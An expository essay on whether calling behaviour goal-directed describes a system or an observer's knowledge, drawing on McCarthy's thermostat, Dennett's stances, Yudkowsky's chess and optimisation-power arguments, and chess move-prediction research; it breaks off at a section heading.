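# Whether goal-directed behaviour is a property of systems or a statement about the observer's knowledge

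## What is in dispute when behaviour is called goal-directed?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends towards some end state and that people explain or predict by reference to that end. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, uses the examples of a dog carrying a bone across the garden to bury it and a self-driving car changing lanes to reach a car park. Samengo adds that a single trip is not enough to show that a car drives itself; the car has to arrive at the same spot from different starting points and in different traffic.

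Hardly anyone denies that some systems behave in ways people call goal-directed. The dispute is over whether the term states a fact about the system or about the speaker, who can tell where the system will end up but could not work out how it will get there. Philosophers and engineers have argued about this since at least the 1940s, and it now matters in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard note in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, want to detect goals that emerge in a system and might otherwise go unnoticed. Whether anyone can build a detector for goals depends partly on whether there is something in the system to detect.

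### A thermostat, a child and an engineer

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy discusses about the simplest case there is, a thermostat. It turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees. A child in the house says that the thermostat wants the room at 20 and turns on the heating when it thinks the room is too cold. The engineer who built it says that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes an electrical contact.

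The child and the engineer would make most of the same predictions about the thermostat. If someone opens a window in January, both expect the furnace to come on. If someone stands a hot lamp beside the thermostat, both expect the room to go cold, the child because the lamp will fool the thermostat and the engineer because the strip will stay warm. If the engineer secretly cuts the wire to the furnace, the engineer expects a cold room and the child a warm one, but only because the child doesn't know about the cut. Telling the child would remove the disagreement.

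The question remains whether the child's sentence was true. The engineer can drop the word "wants" without losing any predictions about this device, but the child has nothing to replace it with. The child may have been describing the same feature of the thermostat that the engineer describes in terms of strips and contacts, or "wants" may only have filled a gap in the child's knowledge.

McCarthy thought the ascription legitimate, "partly as a provocation". He gave the thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He granted that nobody needs any of this to understand thermostats. His general reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines were "epistemological", in that people have limited ability to acquire knowledge and predict with it, and ascribing beliefs helps them cope. His view is therefore close to the child's. But he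 also noticed that the beliefs and the goal vary less across all possible thermostats than the mechanisms for measuring temperature do. Replacing the metal strip with an electronic sensor, for example, changes the engineer's account but not the child's.

### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

In this debate, an observer is anyone or anything that predicts a system's behaviour with limited information and computing power. The child and the engineer are both observers, and a program that forecasts heating bills would be one too.

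An observer can try to predict the individual steps a system will take (*move prediction*) or the class of final states a process will end in, whatever the steps (*outcome prediction*). For the heating, the moves are the furnace switching on and off through the night, and the outcome is the temperature at breakfast. The child predicts the outcome well but the moves very badly. The engineer does better at the moves, but would still struggle to name the minute at which the furnace will fire, since that depends on the wind and on whether someone leaves the back door open.

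Predictions can be compared using probabilities, which run from 0 (the observer rules the event out) to 1 (the observer is certain of it). Probability here depends on what the observer knows, so two people can give the same event different probabilities without either being mistaken. Information is measured in bits. An event of probability 1/2 carries one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another, so an event of probability 1/1,024 carries ten. In general, an event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, which means the same event carries more bits for an observer who expected it less.

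Suppose a visitor who has never seen central heating thinks the kitchen could be at any of 16 whole-number temperatures at breakfast, all equally likely. When it turns out to be 20 degrees, the visitor learns four bits. A child who knows the thermostat's "goal" had given 20 degrees a probability of 1/2 and learns only one bit. Knowing the goal made the outcome three bits less surprising to the child, but it barely helps the child predict when the furnace will fire. The gap between predicting the outcome and predicting the steps is much wider when a weak chess player watches a champion and can name the winner but not the moves.

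### Three positions

On the *system view*, goal-directedness is a property of a system, regardless of who observes it. If the thermostat has a goal, it had that goal before the child was born and still has it while the engineer has the cover off. Someone who holds this view can also say that the thermostat has no goal, perhaps because it is too simple, in which case the child is wrong.

On the *observer view*, to call a system goal-directed is to say what an observer can and cannot predict about it. The child's sentence then means "I can tell you what temperature the room will reach, but not how", which is true of the child. The engineer has less reason to say it, but neither of them is mistaken about the thermostat.

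The *relational view* holds that goal-directedness is an objective fact about how well goal-based prediction works for a given kind of observer. Similarly, whether a shelf is within reach depends on whether an adult or a toddler is reaching, but it is not a matter of opinion. Treating the thermostat as wanting 20 degrees works well for anyone who knows only what the child knows and adds little for the engineer, and either of them could check both claims.

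The difference between these three views is easy to miss while one thermostat is working normally. It becomes clear if the child learns how the metal strip works and the thermostat stays the same. On the system view, the thermostat's goal is unchanged. On the observer view, the child's old sentence is now much less useful. On the relational view, the old fact still holds for observers who know only what the child used to know, but a different fact now holds for the child.

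Alternatively, suppose the child stays the same but someone secretly replaces the thermostat with a timer that happens to keep the room at 20 degrees through a mild week. The child's predictions that week are as good as before, so on the observer view the child has the same grounds for talking about a goal. Someone who holds the system view and thinks that having a goal requires responding to the temperature will say that the goal disappeared when the thermostat was replaced. On the relational view, it matters how well goal-based prediction would work in a cold snap, and it would fail.

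The observer view is about attributions of goals that lead to correct predictions. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that people see goals where there are none, which is certainly true. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which simple patterns of motion gave viewers an impression of purpose, and traces some such attributions to the observer's own "interpretive dispositions".

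Authors don't always stay within one position. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle starts from a premise of the system view, that intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about things) is a product of causal features of the brain in humans and animals. If goals need intentionality in that sense, whether the thermostat has a goal depends on whether it shares the relevant causal features, and the child's ignorance doesn't matter. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to the observer view. They conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively" and indicates only the fit between a formal model and the system it models. Yet it seems possible to check whether a given model fits a given system, and a defender of the relational view would start from there.

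*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a famous early paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), contains both of the opposed views within a page. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. That wording, which they admitted was vague, lets the interpreter decide whether behaviour is purposeful. But they also held that the purpose of a voluntary act is "a physiological fact". When a person lifts a glass of water, the person selects the purpose and the muscle contractions follow. They also called some machines "intrinsically purposeful", such as a target-seeking torpedo. They excluded clocks, because a clock's movement has no final condition to arrive at, and guns, because people can fire them at random.

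The torpedo uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal restrict outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. A thermostat works the same way, since the warmth of the room shuts off the furnace that produced it. Those who hold that goal-directedness is a property of systems can point to feedback as a definite feature that an engineer can find by opening the machine. But feedback is an imperfect marker, because Rosenblueth and colleagues also counted a frog's strike at a fly as purposeful, and the strike is over too fast for any signal from the fly to correct it.

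### Turing on intelligence and the observer

Five years later, the mathematician Alan Turing described a case much like that of the child and the engineer, in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Proudfoot quotes the passage in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. Turing wrote that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends on "our own state of mind and training" as much as on the object's properties. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, we are little tempted to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore consider an object intelligent while another does not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

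Turing offered a small experiment to go with this. Someone writes out rules for playing passable chess, and an operator, B, follows them with pencil and paper. C, a rather poor player in another room, plays either against these rules or against A, another poor player, and may find it quite difficult to tell which. Turing said he had done a version of it. B can see the rules but C sees only the moves, so B is in roughly the same position as the engineer, and C as the child.

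On the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's reading of this passage, Turing was nearer to the relational view of intelligence than to the observer view, which the passage can seem to express. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that he treated intelligence as philosophers often treat colour or beauty, as something that depends in part on how observers respond. Theories of this kind appeal to normal observers in normal conditions, so they don't make every response equally correct. Turing also held that whether something counts as intelligent depends partly on its own properties. He applied his view to people too. In a 1952 radio discussion he remarked that someone who can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain regards it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and not as thinking.

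Turing, however, was writing about intelligence, not goals. Someone who learns the rules of a machine's behaviour may no longer be tempted to call it clever, but may still talk about what it is trying to do. McCarthy understood his heating system well, but when the upstairs of his house grew too hot, he still asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. A defender of the observer view could fairly reply that McCarthy knew the rules but could not see the valve, so he too lacked information.

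### Three ways to predict one object

Most later writers use vocabulary introduced by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting the behaviour of a chess-playing computer.

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work for the computer in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to handle. In practice, people reserve this stance for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that the machine will do nothing because it is unplugged.

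From the *design stance*, one ignores an object's physical details and assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions to work out its reply to any move. Most people take this stance towards an alarm clock, an example from *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981). They expect it to ring at the hour it is set for without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken.

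In the *intentional stance*, one treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. With the chess computer, one finds the best move on the board and expects the machine to play it. This is riskier than predicting from the design, because it assumes that the design is good as well as that the machine is in working order. Dennett still thought it was often the only practical method, since the best chess programs of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design.

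The same person can take the intentional stance towards a machine when playing against it, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it. Dennett saw no inconsistency in switching between them. Likewise, the child and the engineer need not contradict each other. The child takes the intentional stance towards the thermostat, and the engineer takes the design stance, or the physical stance once the wire is cut.

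Dennett's wording shifted on whether the intentional stance picks out anything in the machine. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system "only in relation to the strategies of someone" trying to explain and predict it, which is close to the observer view. A decade later he conceded that he had sometimes invited that reading, and he tried to discourage it. He argued that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it then succeeds is "perfectly objective".

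## How can someone predict who wins a chess game but not the moves?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, made the chess argument in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He doesn't know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would make in a game, so he asks what he expects to observe because he believes Kasparov is a highly intelligent player. If he expects nothing in particular, the belief may just be ignorance that he has mistaken for knowledge.

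Yudkowsky makes the problem harder by imagining Kasparov playing Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell these two levels of skill apart. To guess either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. Yet he also believes that Kasparov is the better player, and that belief must affect something other than his guesses about single moves.

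Yudkowsky's belief that Kasparov is the stronger player affects how he expects the game to end. The possible final positions fall into three classes: wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G. (Yudkowsky counts resigning as a move that leads to a lost position.) Each class is enormous, and he can say almost nothing about what the final board will look like. But he puts more probability on the first class than on the other two, and a great many possible final positions would prove him wrong. He can make this prediction because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and thinks Kasparov is strong enough to do it. He needs to know both, since Mr. G wants to win just as much.

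### The drive to the airport

Yudkowsky's other example has no opponent. A local friend drives him to the airport in a distant city he is visiting. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he is confident before he gets into the car that they will arrive. He would be equally confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a completely different route.

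He contrasts this with two more familiar kinds of prediction. The first is simulation, as when an astronomer predicts where the planets will be by starting from where they are now and running a model forward step by step. The second uses a closed-form solution, a formula that takes the same amount of work however far ahead one looks. Suppose a coin lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute. After a hundred minutes it will show heads, because a hundred is an even number. The same rule gives the face after 37 minutes, or any other number, so it can predict any intermediate step without working through the ones before it.

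The passenger's model predicts where the journey will end but not the turn at the next junction. It also works without the starting point, which a simulation would need.

The prediction does depend on some facts about the friend, who must want Yudkowsky to catch the flight and be a good enough planner to get him there. *Belief in Intelligence* calls these "properties of my friend's initial state". The friend must also know the city well enough, which Yudkowsky treats as a relation between the friend and the city, and "hence, a property of both". This last property is so abstract that Yudkowsky can rely on it without knowing any street names.

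Yudkowsky's description of the example suggests that the success of his prediction depends on the friend's goal and planning ability, not only on what he himself knows. The passenger's inability to predict the turns is a fact about the passenger, and a neighbour of the friend's in the back seat might predict every one. But ignorance of the turns doesn't explain why the prediction of arrival comes true. If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss the flight, or had moved to the city that morning and had no map, Yudkowsky would know just as little about the turns but might well miss his plane. A defender of the observer view could answer that "wants" and "good planner" are only the passenger's shorthand for whatever goes on in the friend's brain. Yudkowsky doesn't rule this out in the essay, because he never explains what makes it true that the friend wants something.

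Dennett used a similar case in 1981. Someone hears Mrs. Gardner's side of a telephone call, in which she learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. Without knowing anything about the route or the traffic, the listener predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle.

Yudkowsky thought "intelligence" too narrow a word for what these cases have in common and preferred "optimization process". The term also covers natural selection, since biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism they will find. (He went on to propose a measure of such processes in bits, which he called optimisation power.)

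### A player that draws its moves from the observer's forecast

The spectator's strong expectation that Kasparov will win can't be the sum of many weak expectations about his moves. Yudkowsky shows why with a thought experiment.

Suppose Yudkowsky writes down a probability for each move Kasparov might make in any chess position. A computer then plays chess by drawing its moves at random with those probabilities. In every position, Yudkowsky's forecast is the same for the computer's move as for Kasparov's. But he expects to beat the computer easily, whereas Kasparov would crush him.

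The forecaster's probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Even someone who knows nothing about chess strategy can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37. A computer that picks its moves using those probabilities would then play at random. A better forecaster might leave a 5% chance on each turn for moves that look like blunders. Over 40 moves the computer will play about two of these, and it has only about a one in eight chance of playing none. If the forecaster is well calibrated, Kasparov plays such moves just as often, but he plays them when they are good. Yudkowsky says that he would chuckle at a very unlikely move by the computer and groan at one by Kasparov, although he gave both moves the same probability.

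To see where the difference comes from, suppose that ten times in a game the player must choose between three moves that look equally sensible to the observer, only one of which keeps the win. The observer gives each move a probability of 1/3, whoever is playing. The computer will choose correctly all ten times in about one game out of 59,000. Kasparov, if he is as good as the observer believes, will do so in every game. The observer expects Kasparov to choose the winning move, whichever it is, and doesn't expect this of the computer, but the probabilities given to the individual moves don't include that expectation.

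Chess has no hidden information, so the rules and the board determine which of the three moves wins, and an observer with unlimited computing power could work this out in any position. If that observer gave Kasparov and the computer the same move probabilities in every position, they would also have to give them the same chance of winning against the same opponent. The probability of a complete game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the observer would know which complete games are wins. Yudkowsky says he can expect different results because he is not "logically omniscient" and doesn't keep a probability for every possible game. He can't compute which moves lead to a win, but he separately believes that Kasparov will choose moves that do.

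*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program very like the imaginary computer, trained on 91 million human games to predict people's moves. Several versions played volunteers on Lichess, an online chess site. One version chose each move at random, weighted by how likely it predicted a human of the opponent's strength was to play it. This version played about as well as weaker opponents but scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. Against opponents rated about 2500 (roughly grandmaster level), it performed like a player rated 2136. A version that always played the most likely move for a 2500-rated human did somewhat better, at 2260. Yudkowsky would expect this, since he thought that by choosing the best move he could see, he would beat a computer that only sometimes chose it.

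Another version searched before each move, trying out about 50 possible continuations on average and favouring those from which it expected to win. Against the same class of opponent it performed at 2528, nearly 400 rating points above the version that drew its moves at random. Yet across the whole test set the two matched human moves almost equally often, 55.9% of the time with search and 55.7% without, although the version with search did match more moves above a rating of about 2300. Search makes the program's choice of move depend on where that move leads, which random drawing does not.

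Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tried more directly to predict results from move forecasts. He modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen, using only their games against people outside the group. He then had the models play one another in all 28 pairings, with 10,000 games per pairing, and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players. The results didn't come from move forecasts alone, because he limited each choice to the five most likely moves and used Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, to make the poor ones less likely.

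Hanna measured the gap between simulated and real results as the share of probability that would have to move between win, draw and loss to make them match. With one generic model playing both sides, the gap was 0.164. One way of tailoring the models to individual players reduced it to 0.150. Another made the simulated openings much more like the real players' openings but left the gap at 0.163, so a model can get better at reproducing how people play without getting better at reproducing who wins. Small samples of real games would alone produce a gap of about 0.105, so the true shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest. The eight players are also close in strength, which makes results between them hard to forecast by any method.

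### One result and forty moves

Chess ratings make it possible to put numbers on the two kinds of prediction. Under the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings gives an expected score. As *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) explains, this is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. The formula, which *AlphaViT* (2024) sets out, is

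expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

If A's rating is 400 points higher, the power of ten is 1/10 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the gap is 800 points, about the gap between a good club player and a world champion, the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The chance of winning can be lower than the expected score, because the formula doesn't determine how many games are draws. A score of 0.99 could mean 99 wins and one loss in a hundred games, or 98 wins and two draws. A spectator who knows only the two ratings can therefore give the champion at least a 98% chance of winning.

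Suppose the spectator also tries to predict each of the champion's 40 moves, seeing the opponent's replies as they come. If each guess independently has a 1/2 chance of being right, the chance of guessing all 40 correctly is (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion. The sequence of moves carries 40 bits of information, while the champion's win carries at most 0.03 bits.

Moves in real games aren't independent. A player following a well-known opening will probably follow it for several more moves, so complete successes would be more common than this. But even if they were a million times more common, the spectator would have to wait about a million games for one.

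The result is easier to predict than the moves partly because a game has only three possible results but trillions of possible sequences of moves. That difference in number can't explain the comparison between Kasparov and the randomised player. The possible results and the observer's forecasts of moves are the same for both players, but the observer expects them to fare very differently.

The example also depends on the gap in strength. When two players have equal ratings, the formula gives each an expected score of 0.5, and knowing that both want to win doesn't help predict the winner. Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, found this in practice when he trained a program to predict the moves and results of online games, most of them between players with similar ratings. Its move predictions improved steadily but its result predictions barely improved, which he attributed to blunders and time pressure.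 When two equally strong goal-directed systems work against each other, an observer who knows both goals may still be unable to predict the outcome.

### How often programs guess the right move

The best programs for predicting human chess moves are right about half the time, so a success rate of one half may be generous to a weak spectator. The best-known of these programs are the Maia series, which began in 2020. Their developers train them on human games to predict the move a person will make, including mistakes, rather than to find the best move.

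Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare the Maia models on 884,049 positions from online games. The original models matched the human's move 51.6% of the time, Maia-2 52.0%, and Maia-3, the newest, 57.1%. Guessing blindly among 20 legal moves would be right 5% of the time. Dziwniel and Lu (November 2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, did slightly better by also giving their program each player's remaining time. Under Maia-3's own test conditions, which leave out the first few moves and any play in time trouble, their program scored 57.88% and Maia-3 scored 57.46%. On all positions, the figures were 56.79% and 55.45%. At 57.88% a move, and assuming independence again, a program would get all 40 moves right about once in three billion games.

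These percentages don't measure how much surprise a wrong guess adds. The error scores that Monroe and colleagues report for a small version of Maia-3 convert to about two bits of surprise per move and about one bit for the result of the game. Forty moves at that rate add up to around 80 bits, double the figure in the worked example, where every guess was right.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tested Maia-2 on the games of 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Kasparov. They used the program's highest rating band for all of them, so it would guess the same move in a given position whoever was playing, as in Yudkowsky's example. It matched 45.2% of Kasparov's moves and 44.2% of Nigel Short's. Short is a fair stand-in for Mr. G because Kasparov beat him in their 1993 world championship match. Even after the researchers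 adjusted the program to each player's own games, it matched only 45.3% and 44.7%. These figures aren't enough to predict which of the two would win a match.

Programs fail to predict moves for at least two reasons: people are inconsistent, and a move may have good reasons behind it that the program can't find. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) puts the ceiling for predicting amateurs "far below 100%", because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Monroe and colleagues think that inconsistency explains most of the failures with weak players and that the sophistication of the moves matters more with strong ones. Their evidence is that making the program larger improves its predictions several times as much for strong play as for weak play. Showing it the preceding positions, which may reveal something about the person playing, helps mainly with weak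 players.

If this is right, "unpredictable" covers two situations. A beginner's next move is hard to predict largely because of how beginners play, and a better predictor wouldn't help much, whereas a champion's is hard to predict largely because the predictor isn't good enough. Only the second kind fits the chess argument, in which the observer expects the surprising moves to be good ones.

### Using a goal to predict the moves themselves

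Yudkowsky uses Kasparov's goal to predict how the game will end. Dennett takes the intentional stance towards his chess computer, using its goals to predict its next move. The best move depends on those goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and on the computer's information, which might include facts about its opponent. For example, a different move may be best if the computer has registered that its opponent can't see four moves ahead.

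Dennett called such predictions of a chess computer's moves "very precarious". The opponent may not know what goals and information the computer has, or these may not single out one best move. The opponent may also be worse than the computer at finding the best move, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky starts from. Finally, the computer's design may be flawed.

Human players also have lapses, and Dziwniel and Lu show how these can mislead a predictor. When players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions, a version of the program that was not given the remaining time blundered on only 9.5% of moves, while the version with that information blundered on 11.4%.

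In 1997, the computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a chess match. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well, by making the moves they predicted. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of its moves. But being unpredictable doesn't show that a system is more skilled. Yudkowsky notes that a less capable system can also surprise people if it searches among options they find hard to think about. Perfect play doesn't guarantee a win either. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player.

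By 1981 Dennett was making more modest claims about predicting single moves. He wrote that a typical chess position offers many legal moves but only "perhaps half a dozen" worth considering. The intentional stance can greatly reduce the number of likely moves even when it can't pick out one. Later results support his estimate. Kumar S's program ranked the human's actual move first 55.23% of the time and in its top five 90.95% of the time. For the elite players Hanna studied, the five most likely moves included the actual one about 95% of the time.

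Those programs learned by copying human games, however, and nobody told them to assume that players choose good moves in order to win. Stockfish comes closer to Dennett's method, because it looks for the best move and ignores human habits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* describes a gain of 2.5 percentage points as around half the improvement from Stockfish to the original Maia in matching amateurs' moves, so the whole difference is about five points. Assuming that people play the best move is therefore not much worse, even for amateurs, than studying millions of their games. But this requires a predictor strong enough to find the best move, and the spectator in Yudkowsky's example is not that strong.

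Dennett thought the same pattern held outside chess. Nobody can predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, but an observer can be very confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities today. He saw the lack of detail as a strength, because a prediction that leaves open how the trader will act can still be used to predict how other people will respond.

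## When does a goal predict better than a mechanism?

An observer who can predict a system from either its goal or its mechanism needs a way to choose between them. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay in the same series as the chess argument. He first shows how to measure, in bits, how high a process's outcome ranks among the possible outcomes. He then gives tests for whether it is worth supposing that the process has a goal.

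### Optimisation power

The measure needs a list of possible outcomes and a preference ordering, which is a ranking of those outcomes from worse to better. The observer counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process reached, then divides by the number of possible outcomes. The smaller this share, the greater the optimisation power:

optimisation power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all possible outcomes).

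Suppose a delivery robot could leave a parcel at any of 8,192 addresses, and the observer assumes it prefers addresses closer to the right one. It leaves the parcel at the eighth-best address. Eight of the 8,192 addresses, or 1 in 1,024, are at least that good, so the robot scores 10 bits. It would have scored 13 bits, the maximum for this list, at the right address, and zero at the worst, because every address is at least as good as that one.

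Outcomes are rarely equally likely, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, replaces the share of outcomes with the probability of doing at least this well by default. For the drive to the airport, the default might be a car that turns at random at each junction, which would hardly ever arrive in time for the flight.

Yudkowsky interprets the number as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimisation process. He uses a logarithm because the chances are often tiny. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

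### Tests for ascribing a goal

The formula assumes the ranking is known, but an observer usually has to guess what a system wants. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumbled string of heads and tails. Yudkowsky asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that string. If one did, the string would rank first among about a billion possibilities and score 30 bits.

Yudkowsky's answer relies on description length, the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis together with the data as encoded using that hypothesis. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of that statement. The jumbled string fails this test because it takes 30 bits to specify which string the mind wanted, as many as it takes to write down the string, and the claim that there is a mind adds more bits. Yudkowsky thinks we can use this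 criterion to decide when to take the intentional stance.

He adds that there must be no better description that makes talk of goals unnecessary. If a coin always lands heads, "the coin always wants to come up heads" is much shorter than a list of a thousand tosses. But "the coin always comes up heads" predicts the same tosses without saying that the coin wants anything.

Yudkowsky expects goals to predict better than mechanical explanations when we can disturb a system enough to lose track of its steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Suppose a friend is driving a passenger to the airport and the police close a road on the way. A passenger who had memorised the friend's usual turns can no longer use them to predict the route, but one who relied on the friend's goal still expects to catch the flight. The outcome has to be narrow because anyone could predict, without knowing the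 goal, that the car will end up somewhere in the city.

He calls these criteria "epistemic", meaning that they depend on what an observer knows and can work out. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance towards people, because it could model human brains as it would the moving parts of a machine. People can't model one another this way, so they have good reason to keep talking about what each other want.

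### Five trips to one place

Suppose a car makes five trips across a town with 1,024 possible destinations. It starts somewhere different each time but always ends at the same place. An observer who knows the starting points and considers every destination equally likely needs 10 bits to record where one trip ended, and 50 bits for all five. An observer who supposes that the car is heading for the same place every time needs 10 bits to name the place and nothing more for the individual trips. Encoding that supposition takes a further *h* bits, so the total is 10 + *h* bits, which is 40 − *h* fewer than the first observer needs.

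If someone initially gives the goal hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 33,000, *h* is 15 bits. After one trip the goal description takes 25 bits and the plain record only 10. The plain record is still shorter after two trips, at 20 bits, but from the third trip on the goal description is shorter. This agrees with Samengo's point that a single trip doesn't show that a car drives itself. Yudkowsky describes the same accounting in terms of profit. An observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is a mind, what it wants and how powerful it is, and the goal hypothesis must then predict enough of the remaining evidence to make up for what was used.

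The goal can still save bits if the car sometimes misses its target. Suppose it misses on one of the five trips and, under the observer's hypothesis, it had only a 1/2 chance of arriving each time. Each success now takes one bit to record, and the failure takes about 11. With 10 bits for the target, the total is 25 + *h*, so the goal still saves 25 − *h*.

Another observer already knows the rule the car uses to choose every turn. She can work out each route and its ending from the starting point, so she needs no extra bits to record the five endings. Adding the car's destination would lengthen her description by 10 + *h* bits and save none, even though the car has made the same five trips. She does need enough computing power to apply the rule. Someone who has a chess program's full code but must work through it by hand would still predict better by assuming that the program will win.

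If the observer would have to learn the rule, the choice also depends on what they want to predict. Suppose each trip passes 16 junctions with four equally likely exits. Recording the turns takes 32 bits a trip, or 160 bits for five trips, and the turns determine the endings. Knowing the destination saves at most 50 of those bits, so using the goal to describe the turns takes at least 120 + *h* bits. A rule that takes 100 bits to state would be shorter. But if the observer only wants to know where the car ends up, the goal description takes 10 + *h* bits. If *h* is 15, that is 25 bits, far fewer than the rule's 100.

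I think this calculation favours the relational view over the observer view, at least as an account of the test. It gives different answers for different observers, but none of them chooses the answer. Once we specify what an observer knows, what she can compute and what she wants to predict, anyone can check whether using the goal saves her any bits.

### Which baseline?

Optimisation power also depends on what would have happened without optimisation. Suppose the streets slope so steeply towards the right door that a parcel falling off a cart has a 1/4 chance of reaching one of the eight best addresses. The robot's delivery then scores 2 bits instead of 10.

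A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. Simply counting outcomes misses this difference. A baseline that makes tacos less likely in deserts would capture it, but the commenter thinks finding the correct baseline is "the entire problem".

Abram Demski, who coined "Vingean agency" for the agency an observer sees in a system whose aims it knows but whose actions it can't predict, raises a related difficulty in *Meaning and Agency* (2023). Yudkowsky believes that his friend will get him to the airport on time, so his own beliefs can't serve as the baseline. He has to imagine the friend turning at random while keeping everything else he knows about the city, which requires him to have already singled out the friend as the agent. Demski therefore regards the measure as a sanity check on agents that someone has already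 found, and doubts that it can find them.

Another worry is that someone who knew everything would never be surprised, so nothing would be an optimiser for them. Alex Altair replied in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that the measure gives the surprise an observer would feel if they assumed no optimiser was present, whatever they actually believe. Altair also thinks the measure shouldn't serve as a definition. On his account, a system optimises when its state moves up a ranking, and the bits measure by how much, just as length measures an object without defining "object".

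I think Altair's reply answers this worry, though it doesn't help anyone choose a baseline. It also shows that Yudkowsky's measure and his test can give different results. If the observer who knows every turn keeps the random baseline, she still counts reaching one place out of 1,024 as 10 bits of optimisation, but the goal no longer shortens her description.

Yudkowsky noticed that people judge solutions against different baselines. Humans give little credit to a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He also separates optimisation from effort. One commenter said that finding the highest peak among many seems harder than climbing a single hill, even when a random guess would succeed equally often in both cases. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on the kind of search, since a problem that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

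### Whose ranking?

The number of bits also depends on the preference ordering, as Yudkowsky accepts. He imagines a switch that determines whether the world survives. Forcing it into the right position gives off a little waste heat, so physical disorder doesn't decrease overall. Moving the switch still counts as optimisation relative to the preferences of people who care about the switch but not the heat.

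An observer could cheat by declaring whatever state a system ended in to be its target. *Detecting optimization*, a draft by Altair, compares this with a problem about coins. People who see 20 heads in a row rightly suspect that the coin is biased, even though a fair coin is exactly as likely to produce that sequence as any other sequence of 20 tosses, at about one in a million.

Suppose one coin in 10,000 always lands heads. If a coin picked at random lands heads 20 times in a row, the odds are about 100 to 1 that it is one of these. A jumbled sequence of 20 flips doesn't make a rigged coin more likely, even though a coin could be rigged to produce exactly that sequence. If one coin in 10,000 is rigged to produce some 20-flip sequence, that probability is split evenly among about a million sequences, so the odds stay at 10,000 to 1 against a rigged coin. Altair argues that arbitrary targets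 fail for the same reason.

Altair proposes measuring how special a state is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This would detect patterns that people miss, such as coin tosses that spell out the binary digits of pi. He thinks humans and aliens would agree in most cases that optimisation was happening, because the pattern is there for both to find. However, the length varies somewhat with the programming language, and no general method can compute it. The measure may be nearly independent of the observer in principle, but in practice observers have to rely on the patterns they can recognise.

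### Better outcomes that never happened

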